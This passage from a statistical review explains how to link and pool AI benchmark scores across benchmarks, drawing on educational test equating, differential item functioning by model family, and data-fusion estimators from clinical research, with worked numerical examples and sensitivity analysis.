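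In 1997, during a debate about new national tests, the US Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could link existing state and commercial tests with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. In the *Executive Summary* of *Uncommon Measures* (1999), the Council concluded that a single scale for all the tests was not feasible. Linking fewer tests would not necessarily be feasible either, unless they were very similar in content, format and use. The Council noted that a formula could link even a reading test and a mathematics test, but nobody could interpret the converted scores.

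One reason for this pessimism was that earlier links had differed between groups. In North Carolina, a link from the state's mathematics test to NAEP predicted statewide results well, but researchers had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. On an AI benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that adjustment would be 2 to 4 points. Linn and Kiplinger, in *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress*, found that links for boys and girls were similar at low scores but diverged at high ones. A similar divergence among AI models would matter most for the leading models, which are usually the ones people most want to compare.

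Links can also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP, probably because teachers adapted their lessons to the state tests. AI developers can have the same effect by training their models for a well-known benchmark. An old link would then overestimate how well newer models do on a benchmark that developers had not targeted.

According to the National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, having more test-takers makes a link more accurate, but its consistency across groups depends on the tests and on what the test-takers have learned. The main danger is that an inconsistent link can look fine. Dorans and Holland warned in 2000, as quoted in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, that with unsuitable tests "there is rarely any indication in the data to alert us". The article replies that testers who check how each question behaves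 would find plenty of warnings. Both points are reasonable, because answers to individual questions can reveal a problem that total scores conceal.

### Regressing new scores on old ones

If several models have scores on both benchmarks, the simplest check is to plot their new scores against their old ones and fit a line. The slope estimates the scale factor, and a slope of one means the new benchmark only shifts every score by the same amount. Costa applied this check to the seven models with results on both versions of METR's time horizons, Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model accounts for the result.

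With this slope, a model whose horizon is twice as long as another's on version 1.0 has a horizon about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. Similarly, if models' horizons doubled every 7 months on version 1.0, the same models' horizons would double about every 5.8 months on version 1.1.

For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa had six shared models and tried four ways of expressing the scores.

| Scale | Slope |
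|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (similar to log-odds, but based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

Results from the same six models can therefore fit a pure shift or a scale factor of almost two, depending on how scores are expressed. Suppose a new benchmark is harder by exactly one unit of log-odds for every model. Models that scored 70%, 80% and 90% on the old benchmark then score 46%, 60% and 77% on the new one. The slope of new scores against old ones is exactly 1 in log-odds, but about 1.5 in percentage points and 2.0 in logarithms of the score.

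An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before looking at the slopes. Log-odds and probits are natural choices for scores bounded between 0% and 100%, though Costa notes that this does not make either uniquely correct. If the final comparison is in percentage points, a constant shift in log-odds will not cancel out.

Costa's two samples are also very small, so tests on them can reliably detect only slopes that differ from one by about 25% or more. If the true slope for MMLU and MMLU-Pro were the estimated 0.976, the test would have detected the difference from one only about 6% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate. The log-odds result is therefore consistent with a pure shift but is weak evidence for one.

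Choosing the shared models carefully can help as much as adding more of them. The standard error of the slope is roughly

spread of the points around the line / (standard deviation of the old scores × √number of models).

Doubling the spread of the old scores has the same effect as testing four times as many models. If Costa's seven models had covered twice the range, the test could have detected a departure of about 13% instead of 25%. Before retiring a benchmark, an evaluator should therefore run weak, middling and strong models on its replacement, not just the latest ones.

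Ordinary regression also treats the old scores as exact. If a tenth of their variance is noise, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.9 on average. The METR slope was above 1, so noise in the old horizons probably made its difference from 1 look smaller than it was. Costa recommends methods that allow for errors in both sets of scores.

To check whether a link is the same for every model, the National Research Council recommends fitting it separately for each group and comparing both the slopes and the offsets. In the two-family example, both families have a slope of exactly one, but the link fails for comparisons between them because their offsets differ. A slope of 1.2 does no harm if it applies to every model, since the evaluator can convert the scores.

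Seven models are too few to divide into groups. In Costa's sample of 62 models, all 26 with a METR horizon were closed models, whose weights are not public, so the sample can't be used to test whether the link between METR's versions also holds for open models.

If no model has taken both benchmarks, an evaluator might match models on other characteristics, such as their scores on a third test. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) studies this approach for school exams. It works only if pupils with the same characteristics would have the same distribution of scores in both groups. That condition can fail when the third test has an easy and a hard version. In the paper's simulations, putting those two versions on one scale before matching reduced the bias, especially when the third test was strongly correlated with the exam. Matching AI models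 on MMLU scores from different harnesses would create the same problem.

### Looking for questions that favour one family

*Differential item functioning* (DIF) means that a question is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability. If Qwen models answer a question correctly 70% of the time and equally capable Llama models answer it correctly 50% of the time, the question favours Qwen by 0.85 in log-odds.

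DIF can cancel within a benchmark if some questions favour Qwen and others favour Llama, but it produces link error when the balance differs between benchmarks. Suppose every question favours one of the two families by 10 points. If 60% of the questions favour Qwen on one benchmark and 40% do on another, Qwen models gain 2 points relative to Llama models on the first and lose 2 on the second. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model through a link that doesn't account for this difference will then give an error of 4 points.

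Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined how much DIF affects rankings. They used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, and studied five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They added a family effect for each question to a version of the IRT model that allows for many skills. This effect estimates how much easier the question is for that family's models than their other answers would suggest.

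Their test had three steps:

1. They divided the models' owners into two halves, so that no owner's models were in both.
2. Using one half, they estimated the family effects and kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families. They did this separately within each subject and difficulty band, and weighted the remaining questions so that each subject and band counted as much as before.
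3. They scored the other half's models on these low-DIF questions, then swapped the two halves and repeated the process.

The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Among pairs of models from different families, 2.5% to 4.2% changed order. Zheng and Yang then looked at near-ties, which were pairs from different families and owners with original scores within one percentage point of each other.

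Some models with nearly tied scores would change order by chance on any shorter test. To measure how many reversals come from halving the test alone, Zheng and Yang built a matched-random control by drawing 1,000 random sets of questions for each benchmark. Each set had the same number of questions from every subject and difficulty band as the low-DIF set, and used the same weights, but ignored DIF.

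| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random sets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF set did. For MMLU-Pro, the reversal rate is close to the 50% expected by chance, so a lead of less than one point on the full benchmark is a very poor predictor of which model leads on the low-DIF questions. The control is necessary because a third of WinoGrande's near-ties also changed order, but random questions had the same effect.

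Only part of the excess comes from differences between families. Near-tied models in the same family also changed order more often on low-DIF questions than on random ones, by about 10 points in each of the four benchmarks, so removing high-DIF questions changes the test in other ways too. Pairs from different families had an additional excess of 6.7 to 18.0 points, which measures the family effect better than the last column of the table does.

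The size of the excess also depends on the statistical method. When Zheng and Yang estimated the models' abilities differently, the excess fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points on the four benchmarks. It remained when they left out each family in turn, so the finding did not depend on any one family.

Many of the family effects seem to be real properties of the questions. When Zheng and Yang estimated them separately from each half of the owners, between 31.5% and 38.5% of the questions with the most DIF in one half were also among those with the most in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Switching to low-DIF questions raised every family's average score on at least one benchmark and lowered it on at least one other. A correction for DIF would therefore have to be specific to each benchmark, rather than a fixed number of points added to all Qwen scores.

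The low-DIF questions are not necessarily a better test. If Qwen models are better at chemistry, a chemistry question may show DIF because it measures that skill correctly, and removing it would discard useful information. Zheng and Yang allowed for many skills to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that some differences in capability may remain. They also had two language models compare 250 high-DIF questions with similar low-DIF ones, and found no type of content that reliably explained the difference. The study covered five older benchmarks, mostly with fixed answer choices, so the results could differ for newer tests of AI agents.

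Groupings other than model family also matter. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared 108 general models with six reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. Relative to their own average, the reward models did better on tests of which answer people prefer and worse on factual tests. These departures were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability, larger than the adjustments for ethnic groups in North Carolina. A link between the two kinds of test fitted only to general models would therefore underestimate reward models' preference scores.

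Errors in the answer key can have a similar effect. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the answers that Land and Bikel's method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that kind of test. Either way, its score on those questions converts to other benchmarks differently from the other models' scores.

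### Asking whether two benchmarks measure one thing

More fundamentally, a link can fail because the two benchmarks measure different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested for this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or refusal of harmful requests. If the benchmarks do measure those concepts, benchmarks in the same group should rank models similarly (*convergence*), and more similarly than benchmarks in different groups (*discrimination*).

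They excluded four benchmarks that could no longer separate the models well, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format. Of the remaining 48, they could also analyse 37 question by question. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one IRT model that gave each AI model a single ability for both, and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two IRT models predicted answers they had held back.

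They measure prediction with the *AUC*, the chance that the fitted model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much the AUC rose, on average, when the fitted model used a separate ability for each benchmark. A value near zero means one shared ability is enough.

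| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Rankings on capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently, but they often correlated just as strongly with rankings on benchmarks with a different label. A shared ability also predicted answers about as well for a knowledge and a reasoning benchmark as for two reasoning benchmarks. These findings make it more plausible to put such benchmarks on one scale, though they suggest that separate "knowledge" and "reasoning" scores may not add much.

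Safety benchmarks are harder to combine. Among those labelled refusal, safety detection or bias, correlations between model rankings varied widely and were often near or below zero, so two bias benchmarks can rank models in unrelated ways. Desai and colleagues point out that this does not make either benchmark bad, because a word like "bias" covers several problems. But an evaluator who pools benchmarks because they share a label has no good reason to expect a stable link between them.

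Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case for separate scores. An over-refusal benchmark tests whether a model wrongly rejects harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, so averaging the two scores would hide the trade-off.

Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations, where the correct answer is often that there isn't enough information. A model can get these questions wrong through poor reasoning as well as social bias. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

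How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its subject in predicting how strongly it correlates with other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared three score formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers marked by a language model. In predicting the correlation between benchmarks, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, marked by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

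This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the benchmarks with language-model judges tested refusal. The analysis also covered reasoning and comprehension, but it could not easily separate the effect of the judge from that of the subject matter. Two other findings are more direct evidence that benchmark design affects scores. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal benchmarks. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark also agreed more than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks.

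### Why a high correlation is not enough

Evaluators often justify a link by reporting that two benchmarks are highly correlated. But a rank correlation does not measure the scale factor, and an ordinary correlation depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose models' scores typically differ from the line's predictions by 5 points. If the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.97. Among a group of leading models whose predicted scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is 0.71. In both cases, the link's estimate of the difference between two models is typically off by about 7 points.

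Desai and colleagues' sample ranged from models with half a billion parameters to models with hundreds of billions, so general ability probably explains much of the correlation between benchmarks. They acknowledge that their analysis does not remove its effect. The two methods also disagreed on some pairs of benchmarks. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a correlation of 0.57 with EntityMatching, which tests whether two records describe the same thing, but modeling separate abilities for the two raised the AUC by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal.

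A better check is to measure how much the link varies between groups. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposes measures based on the root mean square of the differences between each group's link and the overall link. In the two-family example, an old score of 70% converts to 60% for family 1, 54% for family 2 and 57% overall, so the root mean square difference at that score is 3 points. Using the overall link there would put a comparison between the families off by 6 points. *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results* also recommends checking that converted scores have a similar distribution to actual scores in any population where people will use the link.

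AI evaluators can test the link by leaving out one developer at a time, estimating the link from the others, and predicting the omitted developer's scores. A link estimated from family 1 alone predicts 60%, 70% and 80% for the models in family 2, which actually scored 54%, 64% and 74%. Every prediction is 6 points too high, even though the correlation is 0.98.

With only a few developers, this check gives a rough estimate of the typical link error. If developers' offsets follow a bell curve and the evaluator has measured them precisely for five developers, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With ten developers, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times. If the estimate from five developers is 3 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 points to almost 9.

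## Estimators that borrow less when the sources disagree

An evaluator often has a link that looks plausible but nobody has shown to hold for the two models being compared. One option is to borrow less the more the two sources disagree. To compare the methods that do this, suppose A leads B by 4 points on the primary rubric and by 6 points on the auxiliary rubric after conversion. Each rubric has 500 unpaired items per model, so each lead has a standard error of 3.1 points. Ordinary pooling gives a lead of 5 points with a standard error of 2.2.

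### Pooling only if the sources agree

Test-then-pool combines the two estimates only if they don't differ significantly, so it requires only the estimates and their standard errors. Here the estimates differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 4.4 for the difference, so the evaluator pools them and reports 5 points.

The method pools fully or not at all. At the 5% level, the evaluator pools whenever the gap is below 8.6 points. An auxiliary lead of 12.5 points would give a pooled lead of about 8, but a lead of 12.7 would fail the test and the estimate would drop to 4. The test also has little power to detect a harmful link error, as explained earlier.

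### Weights that fall as the gap grows

A smoother method uses the weight that Oberst and colleagues derived for a known link error, but puts the observed gap in its place:

w = v₁ / (gap² + v₁ + v₂).

With a gap of 2 points, the auxiliary estimate gets a weight of 41% and A's lead is 4.8 points. With a gap of 8.5 points, its weight falls to 10%. In this example, the method never moves the estimate more than 1.1 points from the primary one.

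Borrowing less when the estimates disagree loses some precision if the link is right. The two estimates still differ by chance, so the auxiliary data get an average weight of about 33% instead of the ideal 50%. If the link is wrong, the added error is limited. According to *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, Oberst and colleagues proved that the mean squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the primary data alone when the two estimates are independent.

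A variant by Chen and colleagues treats small gaps as zero and subtracts a fixed allowance from larger ones before correcting for them. It never fully corrects for a bad link, because the allowance stays in the estimate however large the gap becomes. In the example, an allowance of one standard error would leave a permanent bias of 2.2 points. The review advises against this method.

*Shrinkage estimators* in the tradition of Charles Stein need several comparisons at once, such as A's lead on each of K kinds of task. They move all the primary leads towards the auxiliary ones. If the primary leads are equally precise, they all move by the same proportion,

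(K − 2) × v₁ / (sum of the squared gaps),

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose there are four kinds of task with 125 items per model in each, and the gaps are 5, −3, 8 and −2 points. The primary leads then move 75% of the way. If every gap were twice as large, they would move 19% of the way.

With at least three independent comparisons, this lowers the total squared error on average, even if the auxiliary leads are biased. The guarantee covers only the total, so the error can still rise for one kind of task or for A's overall lead, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

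### Power priors

A *power prior*, a method from Bayesian statistics, raises the likelihood of the auxiliary data to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each auxiliary item counts as a fraction of a primary one. With η = 0.5, the 500 auxiliary items per model count as 250. Their weight falls from a half to a third, and A's lead is 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.5.

If an expert fixes η in advance, the weight stays the same however much the sources disagree, so a link error of 30 points would still shift the estimate by 10. An analyst can instead treat η as unknown and estimate it with the other parameters. The first version of this method left out a term that depends on η, and it gave the outside data almost no influence even when the two sources agreed. Later versions restored the term, and some also include a parameter for how similar the sources are.

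A newer version, the *power likelihood*, uses the η that best predicts the primary data. This can go wrong because the prediction covers the whole distribution of scores, while the evaluator cares about the difference between A and B. Auxiliary scores that match the primary ones in level and spread could receive a high η even if they give the wrong difference.

### The elastic estimator

In *Elastic integrative analysis of randomised trial and real-world data for treatment heterogeneity*, Yang, Gao and colleagues developed a form of test-then-pool with a threshold chosen from the data. To study which patients with early-stage lung cancer benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, they used a trial of 319 patients and a registry of 15,166 patients whose treatment was not randomised.

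The method uses individual records and has three steps:

1. Estimate the treatment effect from the trial alone, and measure how badly the registry data fit that estimate.
2. Use the misfit to estimate the registry's bias, and calculate which threshold would give the smallest mean squared error if that estimate were right.
3. Pool the data if the misfit is below the threshold, and otherwise use only the trial.

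These estimators therefore borrow less as the estimated bias grows. Their weakness is that the bias estimate is noisy, so a moderate bias can look small by chance.

The yes-or-no decision also makes the uncertainty hard to calculate. The usual bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, gives wrong answers when a tiny change in the data can flip the decision. Testing on one half of the data and estimating on the other doesn't solve this, because the decision still depends on chance. Yang and colleagues calculate an interval for every plausible amount of bias, then report the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. When the misfit is very large, they use an ordinary interval.

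In the simulations, these intervals contained the true value about 93% to 96% of the time. With no bias, they were only about 11% narrower than intervals from the trial alone, and with moderate bias they were slightly wider. Always pooling produced intervals less than half as wide as the trial's, but their coverage fell to about 75% with moderate bias and 3% with the strongest bias.

In the lung cancer data, the elastic method pooled the data. The trial alone gave an estimate that chemotherapy lowered the risk of death within three years by 9.4 percentage points, but the interval included zero. The elastic estimate was 7.6 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 11.5. Ordinary pooling also suggested that patients with larger tumours benefited more, but the elastic interval for that pattern included zero.

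### Why moderate link errors do the most harm

This table shows the typical error in A's lead, in points, when two of these methods are used on the example with 500 items at different link errors. With the primary data alone, the typical error is 3.1.

| Link error | How often the test rejects pooling | Always pool | Test-then-pool | Weight based on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
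| 4.4 | 17% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 8.8 | 52% | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 13.1 | 85% | 6.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 21.9 | 99.9% | 11.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Test-then-pool does worst in the middle rows. The test misses a link error of 8.8 points about half the time, and pooling then puts the estimate off by 4.4 points on average. An error of 21.9 points would bias the pooled estimate much more, but the test almost always detects it.

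The review found the same pattern when it compared more methods on simulated trials. The simulated bias came from unrecorded differences between patients rather than a wrong link, but these estimators respond to the gap whatever its cause. Most of them did harm when the bias was between about 2 and 5 standard errors of the primary estimate, which is 6 to 15 points in the example above.

No method was best in every case, and those that gained most from unbiased data did worst in this danger zone. When the outside data were unbiased, the power likelihood came close to the lowest possible error, and its intervals were almost 45% shorter than those from the trial alone. At worst, though, fewer than 60% of its 95% intervals contained the true value. The gap-based weight gained less but kept its coverage closer to 95%.

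The reviewers found the elastic estimator to be among the riskier methods, but in Yang and colleagues' own simulations it had the smallest mean squared error in every scenario. Yang and colleagues' theory gives some support to the reviewers' finding, because it shows that with any fixed threshold, a gain at zero bias comes with a loss at some larger bias.

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment can't affect. It can help to detect bias, because any apparent effect on it must come from bias. An AI evaluator could rewrite one set of answers in A's style and in B's style without changing their substance, then check whether the auxiliary judge marks the two versions differently. In the simulations, a control that captured most of the bias gave large gains and kept coverage near 95%. A weak or irrelevant control made the estimator overconfident and was worse than having none. The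 rewritten answers, for example, would reveal bias related to style but not bias from the choice of tasks.

### Using outside data only to make predictions

Some methods avoid the danger zone by using the auxiliary data only to predict primary outcomes, then correcting those predictions with the primary data. They never treat the auxiliary lead as an estimate of the primary lead. This approach extends the prediction-powered inference described earlier for judges.

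Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, combined small simulated trials with large, badly biased observational studies. Their estimator predicts each patient's outcome under both treatments, using a blend of evidence from the trial and the observational data. It then adds the average error of those predictions in the trial. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, this correction removes any bias in the predictions, and bad predictions only make the estimate noisier.

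Across 45 settings, the mean squared error of Jung and Yang's method was between 0.40 and 1.00 times that of the trial alone. The ratio was about one half with 300 patients, but the gain was usually small with 3,000, because a larger trial has enough data to estimate the same patterns without outside help. Shrinkage and test-then-pool did no better than the trial alone, and always pooling was 8.6 to 184 times worse. The comparison somewhat favours Jung and Yang's method because the outside data in these settings were heavily biased. The other methods could have gained more with a nearly correct link.

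The estimator can also use the mix of patients in the outside data to make the average prediction more precise. Doing so requires weighting the outside patients to match the trial's, and wrong weights can bias the result.

Simpler versions of this idea are less reliable. In one set of simulations in the review, adding predictions from outside data to the trial's regression shortened intervals by about 12% when those data contained the right pattern. When the outside data lacked that pattern, the typical error rose by up to 77%, though the intervals still contained the true value at close to the stated rate.

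An AI evaluator could use auxiliary scores to make such predictions for each kind of task. Like the adjustment for task difficulty described earlier, this would help most when the two models attempted different tasks.

Li (2026), in *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes*, studies what an estimator measures when its link is false. The paper looks at the effect of crop rotation on maize yields in the American Midwest, where field experiments covered only 11 locations but satellite estimates covered the whole region. The method fits a line that converts the satellite-based effects to the experimental ones, then averages the converted effects over the region.

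If the true relation isn't a straight line, the result is still a weighted average of the true effects, as long as the experiments cover the same range of conditions as the region. In simulations where a straight line was the wrong model, with 100 experimental observations and 10,000 satellite-style ones, the 95% intervals contained this weighted average about 92% to 93% of the time.

However, the weights may not be the ones the researcher wanted, and the proof does not rule out negative ones. The weights matter only when the mix of conditions differs between the experiments and the wider region. If the mix is the same, even a wrong line gives the right average, because the errors of a line fitted with an intercept average zero over the data. An evaluator who calibrates a judge on 100 tasks should therefore draw them at random from the tasks that the final average will cover.

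### When the other benchmark records only passes

In one case, outside data can add precision without a fully known link. *Borrowing Information from an Unidentifiable Model* (Wang, Ma and Zhao, 2025) studies a primary dataset that records people's body mass index and an outside dataset that records only whether each person is overweight, meaning an index of 25 or more. The outside data alone can't show how many units body mass index changes with, say, ten extra years of age. But adding them to the primary data never makes the estimate less precise in large samples.

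This works because the researchers can calculate the overweight label for everyone in the primary dataset, which gives those people both scores. If people in the primary sample are overweight more often than people with the same characteristics in the outside sample, the difference must be due to chance. The researchers can adjust the primary estimate for this difference, using the primary data to choose the size of the adjustment, which is best set to zero if adjusting doesn't help.

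The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The average primary score is a linear function of the recorded characteristics.
- The researchers know the cutoff.
- People with the same characteristics have the same distribution of primary scores in both datasets.

The two datasets can contain different mixes of people if the researchers model that difference correctly. The researchers don't need to know the shape of the score distribution. In some simulations, Wang and colleagues assumed the wrong shape, and the estimates stayed unbiased. Two simpler approaches were badly biased: reducing all the data to pass or fail, and averaging results from separate analyses of the two datasets.

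Their test on real data couldn't show what happens when the third condition fails. From a single health survey, they kept the body mass index for 574 randomly chosen people and only the overweight label for the other 1,690, so the condition held by design.

Suppose one coding benchmark gives partial credit for the share of tests a program passes, and another records only whether it passed them all. The cutoff is 100%, so the evaluator can convert every partial-credit score to a pass or a fail. The linearity condition holds automatically if the only recorded characteristic is which model wrote the program.

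Let r be the correlation between partial credit and passing, n the number of partial-credit tasks per model and N the number of pass/fail tasks. If r is the same for both models, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the A–B difference by

1 − r² × N / (n + N).

With r = 0.8, n = 500 and N = 5,000, the standard error falls by 35%. Even with unlimited pass/fail data, it would fall by only 40%.

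The third condition is the problem for two separate benchmarks. It would hold if both drew tasks at random from the same pool and tested the same model versions with the same harness. But if the second benchmark has tasks that suit A, the adjustment will wrongly treat A's advantage there as bad luck on the first. Suppose partial-credit scores have a standard deviation of 35 points and about half of all programs pass. If A's true lead in pass rate differs by 3 points between the benchmarks, the adjustment will bias the partial-credit comparison by about 1.5 points.

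The analogy also fails if a pass means something other than a high partial-credit score. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that passed every test, so their verdicts don't correspond to any cutoff on the test results.

The problem is easier if the evaluator's primary score is the pass rate and the other benchmark gives partial credit, because the evaluator can convert every partial-credit score exactly to a pass or a fail. Only the difference in tasks then remains.

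### How wrong the link would have to be

Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to estimate the link error. The evaluator assumes different values for it and checks when the conclusion changes. In the original example, let b be the number of points by which the link overstates A's lead. The corrected auxiliary lead is 6 − b, and with equal weights the pooled lead is

(4 + 6 − b) / 2 = 5 − b/2.

| Link error (b) | Corrected auxiliary lead | Pooled lead | 95% interval |
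|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10 | 7 | 2.7 to 11.3 |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 to 9.3 |
| 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 to 8.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −2.3 to 6.3 |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | −4.3 to 4.3 |
| 14 | −8 | −2 | −6.3 to 2.3 |

The pooled lead disappears at a link error of 10 points, called the *tipping point*. For any fixed weight, the tipping point equals the pooled lead divided by the auxiliary weight. But the lead stops being statistically significant at a link error of only 1.4 points, so an evaluator who wants to say that A is significantly better should report that number too.

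Whether 10 points is a reassuring margin depends on what the evaluator knows about the link. The scores alone provide little information about the link error, because the 2-point gap between the sources is compatible with any error from about −7 to 11 points. Results from other models can help. If developers' offsets have a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical link error between two developers' models is 4.2 points, and an error of 10 would be unusual. But if the 3-point estimate comes from only five developers, the true standard deviation could be almost 9 points, which would make a 10-point error ordinary.

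The weights should stay fixed during this exercise. With the gap-based weight, A's lead would never fall below 2.9 points whatever link error the evaluator assumed, so there would be no tipping point. The lack of a tipping point would only mean that the estimate stays close to the primary lead of 4 points, which isn't significant, but it could be mistaken for strong evidence for A.

A report of this comparison could read: "On the primary rubric, A leads by 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10). If the link is exact, pooling gives a lead of 5 points (1 to 9). The pooled lead stops being significant if the link overstates A's lead by 1.4 points, and disappears if it overstates it by 10 points." The report should also give the auxiliary weight, say whether the evaluator chose the weight and the link before seeing the results for A and B, and describe the evidence about how large the link error is.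 Readers who distrust the link can use the primary estimate, and those with their own estimate of the link error can calculate the corresponding pooled lead.
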